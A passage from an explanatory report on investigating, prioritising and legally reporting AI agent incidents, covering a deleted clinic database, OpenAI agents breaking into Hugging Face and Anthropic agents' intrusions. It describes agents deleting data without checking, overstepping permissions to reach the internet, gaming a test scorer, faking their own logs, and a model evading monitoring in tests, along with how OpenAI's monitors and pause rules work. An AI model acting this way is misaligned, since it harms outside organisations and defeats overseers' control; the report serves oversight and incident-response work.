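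The investigators learn from interviews that an administrator had built the database from an old export two years earlier and never renamed the file, and that the scaffolding's set-up guide recommended an account with full permission to delete. Several colleagues say they would have worded the request the same way, so by Reason's test there is no point in disciplining the employee.

| Cause | Group | Conclusion |
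|---|---|---|
| File dates removed from the list | System | Made the deletion much more likely |
| Full permission to delete | Contextual | Allowed a misjudgement to take the booking page offline |
| Misleading file name | Contextual | Made the database look like clutter |
| Vague request | Contextual | Left the agent to decide what the firm needed |
| Took the database for an old export | Cognitive | Led directly to the deletion |
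| Did not check whether the file was in use | Cognitive | Missed a chance to avoid the deletion |
| Training that rewarded finishing over checking | System | Unknown; only the developer could tell |

The table supports recommending that the scaffolding company put the dates back for all its customers and that the hosting firm narrow the agent's permissions. Both recommendations are stronger than reminding employees to word their requests carefully. The investigators should publish the last row as an open question and send it to the developer, since a tendency to act without checking could cause a different accident elsewhere.

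### Mistaken or reckless?

The investigators in the clinic's case accepted the agent's chain of thought as a fair guide to why it deleted the file, and then tested that explanation. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. Anthropic learned this when its own agents intruded into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic explains that the test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet.

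Anthropic's first diagnosis of its cyber incidents, in July 2026, relied on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. The company later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on that evidence alone, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. For its September diagnosis, it reran parts of the transcripts, tested the model in other settings and examined the model's internal activity. One fault it identified was "recklessness", a tendency to keep working on the task even when that could cause harm.

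Just culture's distinction between mistakes and recklessness is still useful for agents, even though nobody needs to discipline a model. If an agent attacks a real company only because it has mistaken the company for part of a simulation, clearer instructions might prevent a repeat, but better information won't be enough if the agent carries on despite signs that the company is real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributes the incidents to both a failure of its own operational security and faults in the model.

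Experts disagree about whether human decisions or the agents' behaviour deserves more attention. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes one who thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind these incidents, since people built the agents to hack and put them in flawed test environments. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is more concerned that agents from several developers kept choosing routes nobody had authorised. An investigation can accept both points, as the clinic did when it blamed both the permissions and the agent's failure to check.

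### Investigating a possible attack

Ezell and colleagues wrote mainly with accidents in mind. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) asks what investigators need when someone may have attacked the agent. Its two lead authors combined input from 23 experts in universities and industry, apparently the paper's other authors, so it is a collection of informed opinions and not a survey of the field.

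The experts would add three things to the record: everything the agent read from or wrote to its stored memory, every task one agent passed to another, and the messages between agents. In the clinic's case, suppose a stranger had planted a false note in the agent's memory two months earlier, describing all exports as safe to delete. That afternoon's log would look the same, and only the older memory records would show that the firm was dealing with an attack. Pustozerova and colleagues worry that even the six months of logs required by European law may expire before anyone recognises a slow-building attack.

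They also point out that nobody has settled what an incident record is for. An engineer wants enough detail to reproduce the failure, while a court wants proof that nobody has altered the evidence. More detail helps with both but increases the risk of exposing private data. Attackers may also target the reporting system. When many agents work at once on machines whose clocks aren't synchronized, investigators can struggle to establish which action came first.

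### Outside investigators at OpenAI

Most of these problems arose in the investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Platformer notes that OpenAI was under no obligation to let them in. The two groups published a 91-page report on 26 August.

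OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the unedited chains of thought. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that the investigators had a little over 90% of the agents' relevant activity on the board. They checked this by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one.

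The investigation was originally planned to last two days. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have relied on a much smaller sample chosen by the company they were investigating.

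Through this extra work, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Early accounts had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers. An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's target programs could not be broken into in the required way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

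Ezell and colleagues would class an impossible task as a contextual factor, along with the shared software server that let the agents find each other. The investigators could say much less about system factors. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which might explain why so many followed requests from strangers. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigators were not allowed to pursue this.

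The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. They could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They also could not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

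These exclusions left out the most important part of the company's response. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents misbehaving for weeks, but the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. A hospital with the same exclusions would let investigators examine the pump but not ask why earlier complaints about it had no effect.

The investigators also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had closed off access to it, even for its own researchers. They therefore couldn't test the effect of changing one condition at a time, the way the hosting firm did with its file dates. There was too much material for them to read, so they had to analyse it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

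GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators found no sign that it had lied, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They would have been more comfortable using a different developer's model for at least some of the checking. Some of the agents' own records were also unreliable, so companies need to keep evidence where agents cannot change it.

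### Was the inquiry independent?

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigation. They took no payment, saw over a thousand unedited transcripts and corrected the public explanation of the attack. They also began while OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation and its staff could still find data for them.

But OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of the agreement and say whether the cuts mattered. They report that OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text, including some context about how the company trained and used the unreleased model. Some critics argued that a report should not be called independent if its subject could edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common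 Dreams, objected that everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and bring in experts such as METR.

The critics are right about the terms of the inquiry. OpenAI decided what the investigators could ask and see, and had the last word on what confidential material they could publish. There is no evidence that this control changed their conclusions, and a company that wanted a whitewash would be unlikely to invite them back twice for more data. The inquiry is good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't settle whether OpenAI handled them responsibly, because nobody independent examined that question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* makes a similar distinction, noting that METR never presented the review as a full root-cause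 investigation.

A right to redact can matter more than it did here. METR could publish its main conclusions in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not an incident inquiry, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When that happens, readers have to trust the investigator's judgement because they can't check it.

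Politicians have also begun to investigate. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). METR's president testified to his subcommittee at the end of that month (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A Senate hearing can put pressure on a company, but senators are poorly placed to review large numbers of transcripts.

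### Making investigations routine

METR had set out a more ambitious plan on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. METR's May 2026 report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the plan.

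The investigators would first establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower first report to get the basic facts out sooner.

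Anthropic has since agreed to an inquiry by METR into its own agents' intrusions, on terms that are closer to the plan:

| | METR's proposal | Inquiry at OpenAI | Agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Running the models involved | All of them | Not the main one | Not known |
| Transcripts | Complete, or the test environments themselves | About 1,300, nearly all from the week of the attack | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
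| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training data | Searches for similar behaviour, and ideally experiments that leave out parts of the data | Excluded | Not known |

METR would probably carry out some of these investigations, so it has an interest in companies adopting the plan. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for work that includes investigating incidents. It therefore depends less on the companies' money than most consultants would, but it still depends on their permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team is getting access similar to an employee's, and says evaluators need independence, including owning no shares in the company. Even if an evaluator owns no shares, a company still has considerable influence over it if the company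 can end its access at any time.

The plan also suits large developers better than the hosting firm, which can't bring in a research team every time an agent deletes a file. England's approach would fit smaller companies. They could decide in advance which incidents deserve a full investigation, hold a short review after the others, and study similar cases together. The developer would need to help with the full investigations, since it may have the only copy of the agent's chain of thought.

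Sometimes no company comes forward to help investigators. The research group Transluce publishes what outsiders can learn from traces that agents leave on the public internet. In October 2026, a volunteer wrote on its blog about what may have been agents searching for historical newspapers across five archives. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists the model and operator as unknown, so investigators had nobody to ask for the instructions or the logs.

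## Which incidents should be handled first?

Few companies can spend weeks investigating every agent incident, so most have to decide which to handle first. That decision depends on severity (how bad a problem is) and urgency (how much acting soon would help). If an agent has permanently deleted some old invoices, the loss is real, but the investigation can wait until Monday. An agent that is looking for a way onto the internet needs immediate attention, even if it has damaged nothing.

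### Three ways to rank a report

Security teams often begin with the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which rates a software weakness from 0 to 10. An analyst answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the weakness over the internet, whether the attack needs a password, and how much data the attacker could read, change or make unavailable. A formula turns the answers into a *base score*.

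NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* describes CVSS as a measure of severity and "not a measure of risk". A weakness has the same base score whether thousands of attackers are using it or none are. Companies can adjust the score for known attacks and for their own circumstances, but if they don't, FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, assumes the worst case. More than half of the roughly 25,000 weaknesses disclosed in 2022 had high or critical base scores, according to Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*, so a team that starts with the high scores still has more than half the list to sort.

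*Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization* (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute introduced in 2019, uses a decision tree instead of a score. In the version made by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, analysts consider whether anyone is exploiting the weakness, whether attackers could automate the attack, whether they would gain partial or total control, and how much the affected systems matter to the organisation and the public. Every path ends in an instruction, from *Track* (repair it on the normal schedule) through *Attend* (repair it sooner) to *Act* (repair it as soon as possible).

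The tree ends in Act if attackers are already exploiting a weakness, can automate the attack, and gain total control of a moderately important system. If nobody is exploiting the weakness yet and the other answers stay the same, it ends in Track. The company that writes a fix, the companies that install it, and the coordinators between them each have their own tree. Separate trees would suit AI agents too, because a hosting firm can remove a permission in a minute, while the developer may need weeks to retrain the model.

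Medicine's best-known scale comes from an American council on medication errors. The index from NCC MERP (2022) classifies each error by how far it got and what harm it did:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error did not reach the patient |
| C | An error reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | Staff had to monitor the patient to confirm there was no harm, or step in to prevent it |
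| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or lengthened one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | Death |

If a nurse sets a pump to ten times the right dose and a colleague notices before starting it, the error is in category B. If the patient stops breathing and staff revive them, the same mistake is in category H. An error belongs in one of the harmful categories if it may have contributed to the harm, so staff don't have to prove the cause before categorizing it.

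*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), a study that asked people to classify 27 scenarios, noted that readers could see some of the index's categories as much the same. The index was meant for tracking errors consistently, and it misleads only when someone uses it to decide what to do next.

### Why harm so far is a poor guide

On 12 May 2026 an OpenAI agent that was missing a file left a note on a shared server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Nobody lost anything, so the note would be in category A or B. Two months later, agents sharing notes in a similar way broke into Hugging Face. A company that dealt with its most harmful incidents first would have reached the notes last, too late for them to serve as an early warning.

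In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drafted eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then applied them to ten cases. In one case, a platform for AI agents had exposed its database. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3 out of 5, but an attacker could have raised it to 4 or 5. The case led to an alert because one criterion covers near misses that reveal a fault also affecting other systems.

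Two other criteria are useful for agents. The first is to group incidents that share a cause, as European rules already require banks to do with computer failures. Twenty lost folders with the same cause probably matter, even if a single lost folder may not matter much. The second is to assess irreversibility separately, in stages: stopping the event, regaining control, restoring the technical systems, and repairing the effects on society. OpenAI could easily delete the agents' notes from its server, but it was harder to undo what a model had learned while training with the message board available.

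Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework on ten cases they had chosen, all of which were incidents. The test therefore can't show how many harmless events the criteria would also escalate, which matters to the people who have to answer the alerts.

### A simple scheme for agents

The following scheme is an illustration that combines parts of the older ones. No organisation uses it, and nobody has tested it. Responders would ask five questions:

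- **Harm:** What damage has the agent done, and is it still growing?
- **Reach:** Who is affected, and are any of them outside the company?
- **Reversibility:** Can someone undo the damage, and for how much longer?
- **Recurrence:** Are similar agents still running under the same conditions?
- **Limits:** Did the agent knowingly cross a limit, or hide what it did?

"Knowingly" here means that the agent got around a limit after its instructions had stated it or an access control had blocked the agent. Responders can judge this without deciding whether a model has intentions. It matters because an agent that works around one restriction may well work around the next, including any that responders add to contain it.

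Adding up points for the answers would let a lack of harm cancel out a serious warning, so the scheme follows SSVC and goes straight to an action:

- **Immediate:** Contain the incident within an hour, day or night, if the harm is still growing. Do the same if an agent has knowingly crossed a limit or hidden something and similar agents are still running.
- **Same day:** Act before the end of the day if people outside the company may be affected.
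- **Weekly review:** Group the remaining reports by cause, and raise the priority of any group that is growing.

The scheme can be tried on the dental clinic's deleted database, the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, and the messages between OpenAI's agents as they stood on 26 May. By then an internal team had noticed the message board and seen agents reaching the internet without permission. Suppose that Anthropic had noticed the tip on the day the agent sent it.

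| Question | Deleted database | False police tip | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The clinic can't see its appointments | Probably none | None |
| Reach | One outside organisation | One police department | OpenAI's own agents, many of which shared a login |
| Reversibility | Yes, from a backup | Yes, until a detective acts on it | Notes, yes; training, not easily |
| Recurrence | Likely until the firm removes the permission | Not known | Already happening |
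| Limits | No limit crossed | Unclear from public accounts | Agents had reached the internet against the rules |
| **Priority** | **Immediate** | **Same day** | **Immediate** |

If one team had all three reports, it should suspend the file agent first, because that takes a minute and patients are waiting. It should then pause the runs that use the message board. The tip comes third, although a call to the police might be quick enough to make without debating its priority.

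Responders should change an incident's priority as they learn more. The first note, on 12 May, would have gone to the weekly review, because the agent had used a login that OpenAI gave it and had only asked for a file. The clinic's case becomes less urgent once the firm has restored the booking page and removed the permission to delete. The Replit agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database would have stayed an immediate priority for longer. The agent had repeatedly been told to change nothing, so restoring the data would not have shown that similar agents were safe to leave running.

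The older schemes give different results:

| Incident | CVSS | SSVC, read loosely | NCC MERP index | Illustrative scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | No score | Attend | E | Immediate |
| False police tip | No score | Track | C | Same day |
| Messages between agents | No score | Attend | A or B | Immediate |

CVSS can't score these events because none of them required an exploitable weakness. It could score the server flaw that agents used to get online in May, but the score would only measure how serious the flaw was and wouldn't explain why agents were looking for one.

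The medication index ranks the database first, the tip second and the messages last. SSVC comes closest to the illustrative scheme if "the agent is already doing this" replaces "attackers are already exploiting this". SSVC's questions about what is happening now and whether it can happen automatically are the most useful thing to borrow.

### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

OpenAI already had a plan for AI safety incidents before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions procedures for judging severity but doesn't publish the criteria. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a more specific process:

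1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token (roughly, every piece of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated reviewers. These examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
2. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring picks up concerning activity.
3. If the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
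4. If those teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The process covers training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all tool use.

The last step would have made the biggest difference on 27 June, when on-call staff found the agents' message board but let the test continue. Under the new rule, the staff would have needed evidence that the alarm was false, but their investigation had just confirmed it was real. They could still have argued that no critical boundary was at stake, so the definition of a critical boundary matters as much as the deadline.

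The escalation rules that OpenAI was drafting after the break-in cover unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round boundaries. Coordination would be escalated even if it had harmed nobody, which corrects a weakness of ranking incidents by harm, where such cases would get low priority.

The two half-hour periods are targets, and the first begins only when the monitoring detects something. OpenAI says its expanded monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence about future incidents because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI pushed it to do so in tests.

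### Alerts for companies that use the model

OpenAI added similar monitoring for customers when it released Astra in September. According to its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, the system checks for signs that an agent has misread its instructions when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. The system can stop the agent and alert the company running it.

If the hosting firm's agent had used Astra, the alert could have reached the firm well before the clinic's receptionist called. The firm would have had to set up a *webhook*, an address on its own server where OpenAI sends automatic messages. The message contains only an identification number, which the firm's software uses to fetch the alert. The alert gives the general type of concern and the identification numbers of the request and response involved. An employee can then find the delete command in the firm's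 own logs.

The monitoring runs while the agent works, so the database might already be gone when the alert arrives. Stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. An alert marked as paused means only that OpenAI registered a block, so the firm still has to check that the agent stopped. OpenAI advises companies to send the agent no further actions, keep the records, and have a person compare what the agent did with the intended task. It also warns against software that automatically retries the blocked work.

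Coverage depends on how the firm's software connects to the model. OpenAI can automatically stop a conversation only if the connection lets it recognise later requests as part of the same conversation. For other requests through the same interface, it sends alerts but does not stop the agent. Another interface, Chat Completions, has no such monitoring, although the system card says the monitoring covers all tool use by customers' Astra agents. Companies that have asked OpenAI not to retain their data may receive an alert without a reason, so they need good logs of their own.

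People who use Astra through ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may see a paused chat with an explanation, and can sometimes let it continue. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users who can't tell whether the task is safe to leave it stopped. This resembles the rule for OpenAI's own staff, except that the person deciding is usually the one who wants the task finished. A company could reduce the pressure to restart by requiring a colleague's approval whenever the agent was about to delete or send something.

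None of these alerts go to affected third parties, so the clinic would still depend on the hosting firm to read the message and call it.

### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous runs but flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones. A person answering the alerts would find a dangerous run in about one of every hundred.

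A second check can reduce false alerts. If it clears 99% of the harmless flags and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 94 real alerts and 100 false ones remain, so almost half the alerts are worth answering. However, the two checks together miss 6 dangerous runs instead of 1. These figures also hold only if the second monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is doubtful if both are versions of one model. The extra checking also takes computing power. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

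OpenAI's monitor sorts suspect behaviour into severity levels up to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 is for behaviour that appears to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its work on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at level 3, none at level 4, and about 7,400 (13.62%) at levels 1 or 2. Spending five minutes on each of those low-level flags would take a person more than 600 hours. It makes more sense to count them by type and investigate any type that suddenly becomes more common. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar approach for harms that never entirely stop, and banks already monitor fraud losses this way.

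Hospital staff who heard too many alarms have turned the volume down, switched alarms off or stopped noticing them. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, warned that an estimated 85 to 99% of alarms from medical equipment needed no response. It had received reports of 80 deaths in alarm-related events over three and a half years. Many of the unnecessary alarms were technically correct, as a flag would be on an agent that slightly overstated how well it did a job.

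According to OpenAI, level 4, the highest alarm, had gone off only by mistake or in deliberate tests. Responders could easily come to assume that the next alert is also a mistake or a test. Regular drills would help, as long as staff don't know beforehand which alerts are drills.

Needless shutdowns also cost money, but pausing can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. If *C* is the cost of a pause, *L* is the loss it would prevent, and *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, pausing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimates that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. If pausing a test costs $50,000 and would prevent a loss of $4 million, the low end of that range, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real problem is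 above 1.25%, or one in 80.

This calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, which would justify pausing at even lower odds. It also leaves out how much 79 needless pauses would try the staff's patience. But acting late can disrupt work too. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

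A pause can also lead to better tests and monitoring. OpenAI suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

### Who should be able to stop an agent?

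During training and testing, anyone on call should be able to stop an agent without asking permission. The people who answer OpenAI's most serious alerts can now end an experiment, and OpenAI is working on a system that would end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. A manager whose deadline depends on the test should not be able to overrule a decision to stop on their own.

Stopping a deployed agent can itself cause damage. If the hosting firm's agent is moving the clinic's database and has deleted the old copy before finishing the new one, an abrupt stop could leave the clinic without a complete copy. The firm can avoid this by making the agent keep the old copy until someone has checked the new one, so that staff could stop the agent at any point. The employee who gave it the task and the firm's on-call engineer should both be able to stop it, and the model's developer should be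 able to when the firm doesn't answer.

Restarting should require more authority than stopping. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board. Whoever approves a restart should first have to read the earlier alerts about the same agents, including those that on-call staff decided not to act on.

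## What must be reported, to whom and how soon?

Once a company has contained an agent incident, it has to decide whom to tell, and the law seldom settles this. Fischer and Presta point out that no American federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have escaped from a test. The main federal law against hacking requires proof that someone meant to break in, which is hard to prove when an agent acted by itself. Data breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to warn the people affected, so when an agent breaks in, that duty falls on the victim, not the developer.

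### The rules in December 2026

Two European and three American sets of rules deal directly with AI incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives the companies that sign it specific deadlines for these reports. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover *frontier developers*, which train models using very large amounts of computing power.

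| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law | National market surveillance authority | Not covered | Postponed in practice |
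| EU code of practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No separate report, but companies record those connected to a serious incident | Applies to companies that signed |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | Only some deception by a model | In force |
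| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | As in California | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities | As in California | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |

The EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 in most cases, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so Article 73 will have little to apply to before then. Of the rules in the table, only the code of practice and SB 53 have much practical effect today.

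The deletion of the dental clinic's database would probably fall outside all five. A booking page isn't a high-risk system, the hosting firm isn't a frontier developer, and a few days of missing appointments are far from a catastrophe.

The deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident. A developer that doesn't notice a breach for two months, as happened with Australia's Medicare portal, has not missed a deadline. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board more than a week before the leaders responsible for incident response did. If the deadline starts only when senior people understand what has happened, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report than a well-run one.

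None of the rules requires companies to finish investigating before they first report. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and California lets developers amend theirs. Companies that sign the EU code agree to send a first report, then an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI said its email about the Medicare breach was late because it wanted to give a complete account, which would be a weak justification under any of these rules.

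### Why California received no report

At a hearing in the state legislature on 10 August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets four triggers, and it is easy to see why the first three failed:

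1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured. The agents stole data from Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
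3. A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour.

Whether the fourth applies is open to argument. The outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for evaluations doesn't obviously apply. The answer then depends on whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. An official could reasonably argue that breaking into one technology company is a long way from killing 50 people. But it is hard to imagine much clearer evidence of that risk, short of an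 actual catastrophe, than about 700 agents joining an attack on an outside organisation and some of them hiding what they had done.

Legislators amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If losing control of a model were reportable by itself, the agents' escapes onto the internet would probably have qualified.

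State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attack is a good fit for the part about a model acting on its own, but OpenAI could have disputed that it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

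Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the hack. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described the law's definition as narrow and wrote that no breakout so far had clearly met it.

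### The case in Brussels

On 31 July a European Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each described their incidents to the Commission privately before the public heard of them, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public the day after it discovered its role, so it apparently told the Commission within about a day. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

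OpenAI might have been required to file an earlier report. On 5 July its responders found that agents had taken over one of the company's own servers at administrator level. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach as the code defines it, the five-day deadline was 10 July, the day before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, probably couldn't have prevented anything in a day. But to write the report, somebody at OpenAI would have had to explain what the agents had been doing on the server.

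It is less certain whether the Act itself required any report than whether the code did. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers the four kinds of harm listed for Article 73, and the Hugging Face attack arguably caused none of them. The Commission's guidelines treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. It judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that day that the first requests under the new powers had gone to providers of the most advanced models. The Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments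 they can't break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

The Commission told Bloomberg in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though many accounts, including Fischer and Presta's and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), describe this as an investigation. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings against both companies to open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

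If proceedings open, the main dispute will probably be about the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exempts both companies' incidents, since both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources describe the opposing view, that the incidents could show that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

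The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but this may not help the Commission, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, not for a test that escapes. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, however, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using by 10 July. OpenAI would find it harder to describe the tests of that model as research on something not yet on the market.

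The Commission is also looking into the report it received about the German wiki. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier: "We have seen many losses of control recently." The Next Web points out that the wiki incident doesn't clearly fall under the code's deadlines for security breaches or serious harm, so OpenAI may have told the Commission more than it had to. No rule required OpenAI to tell the wiki's moderators anything.

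### OpenAI's rules for itself

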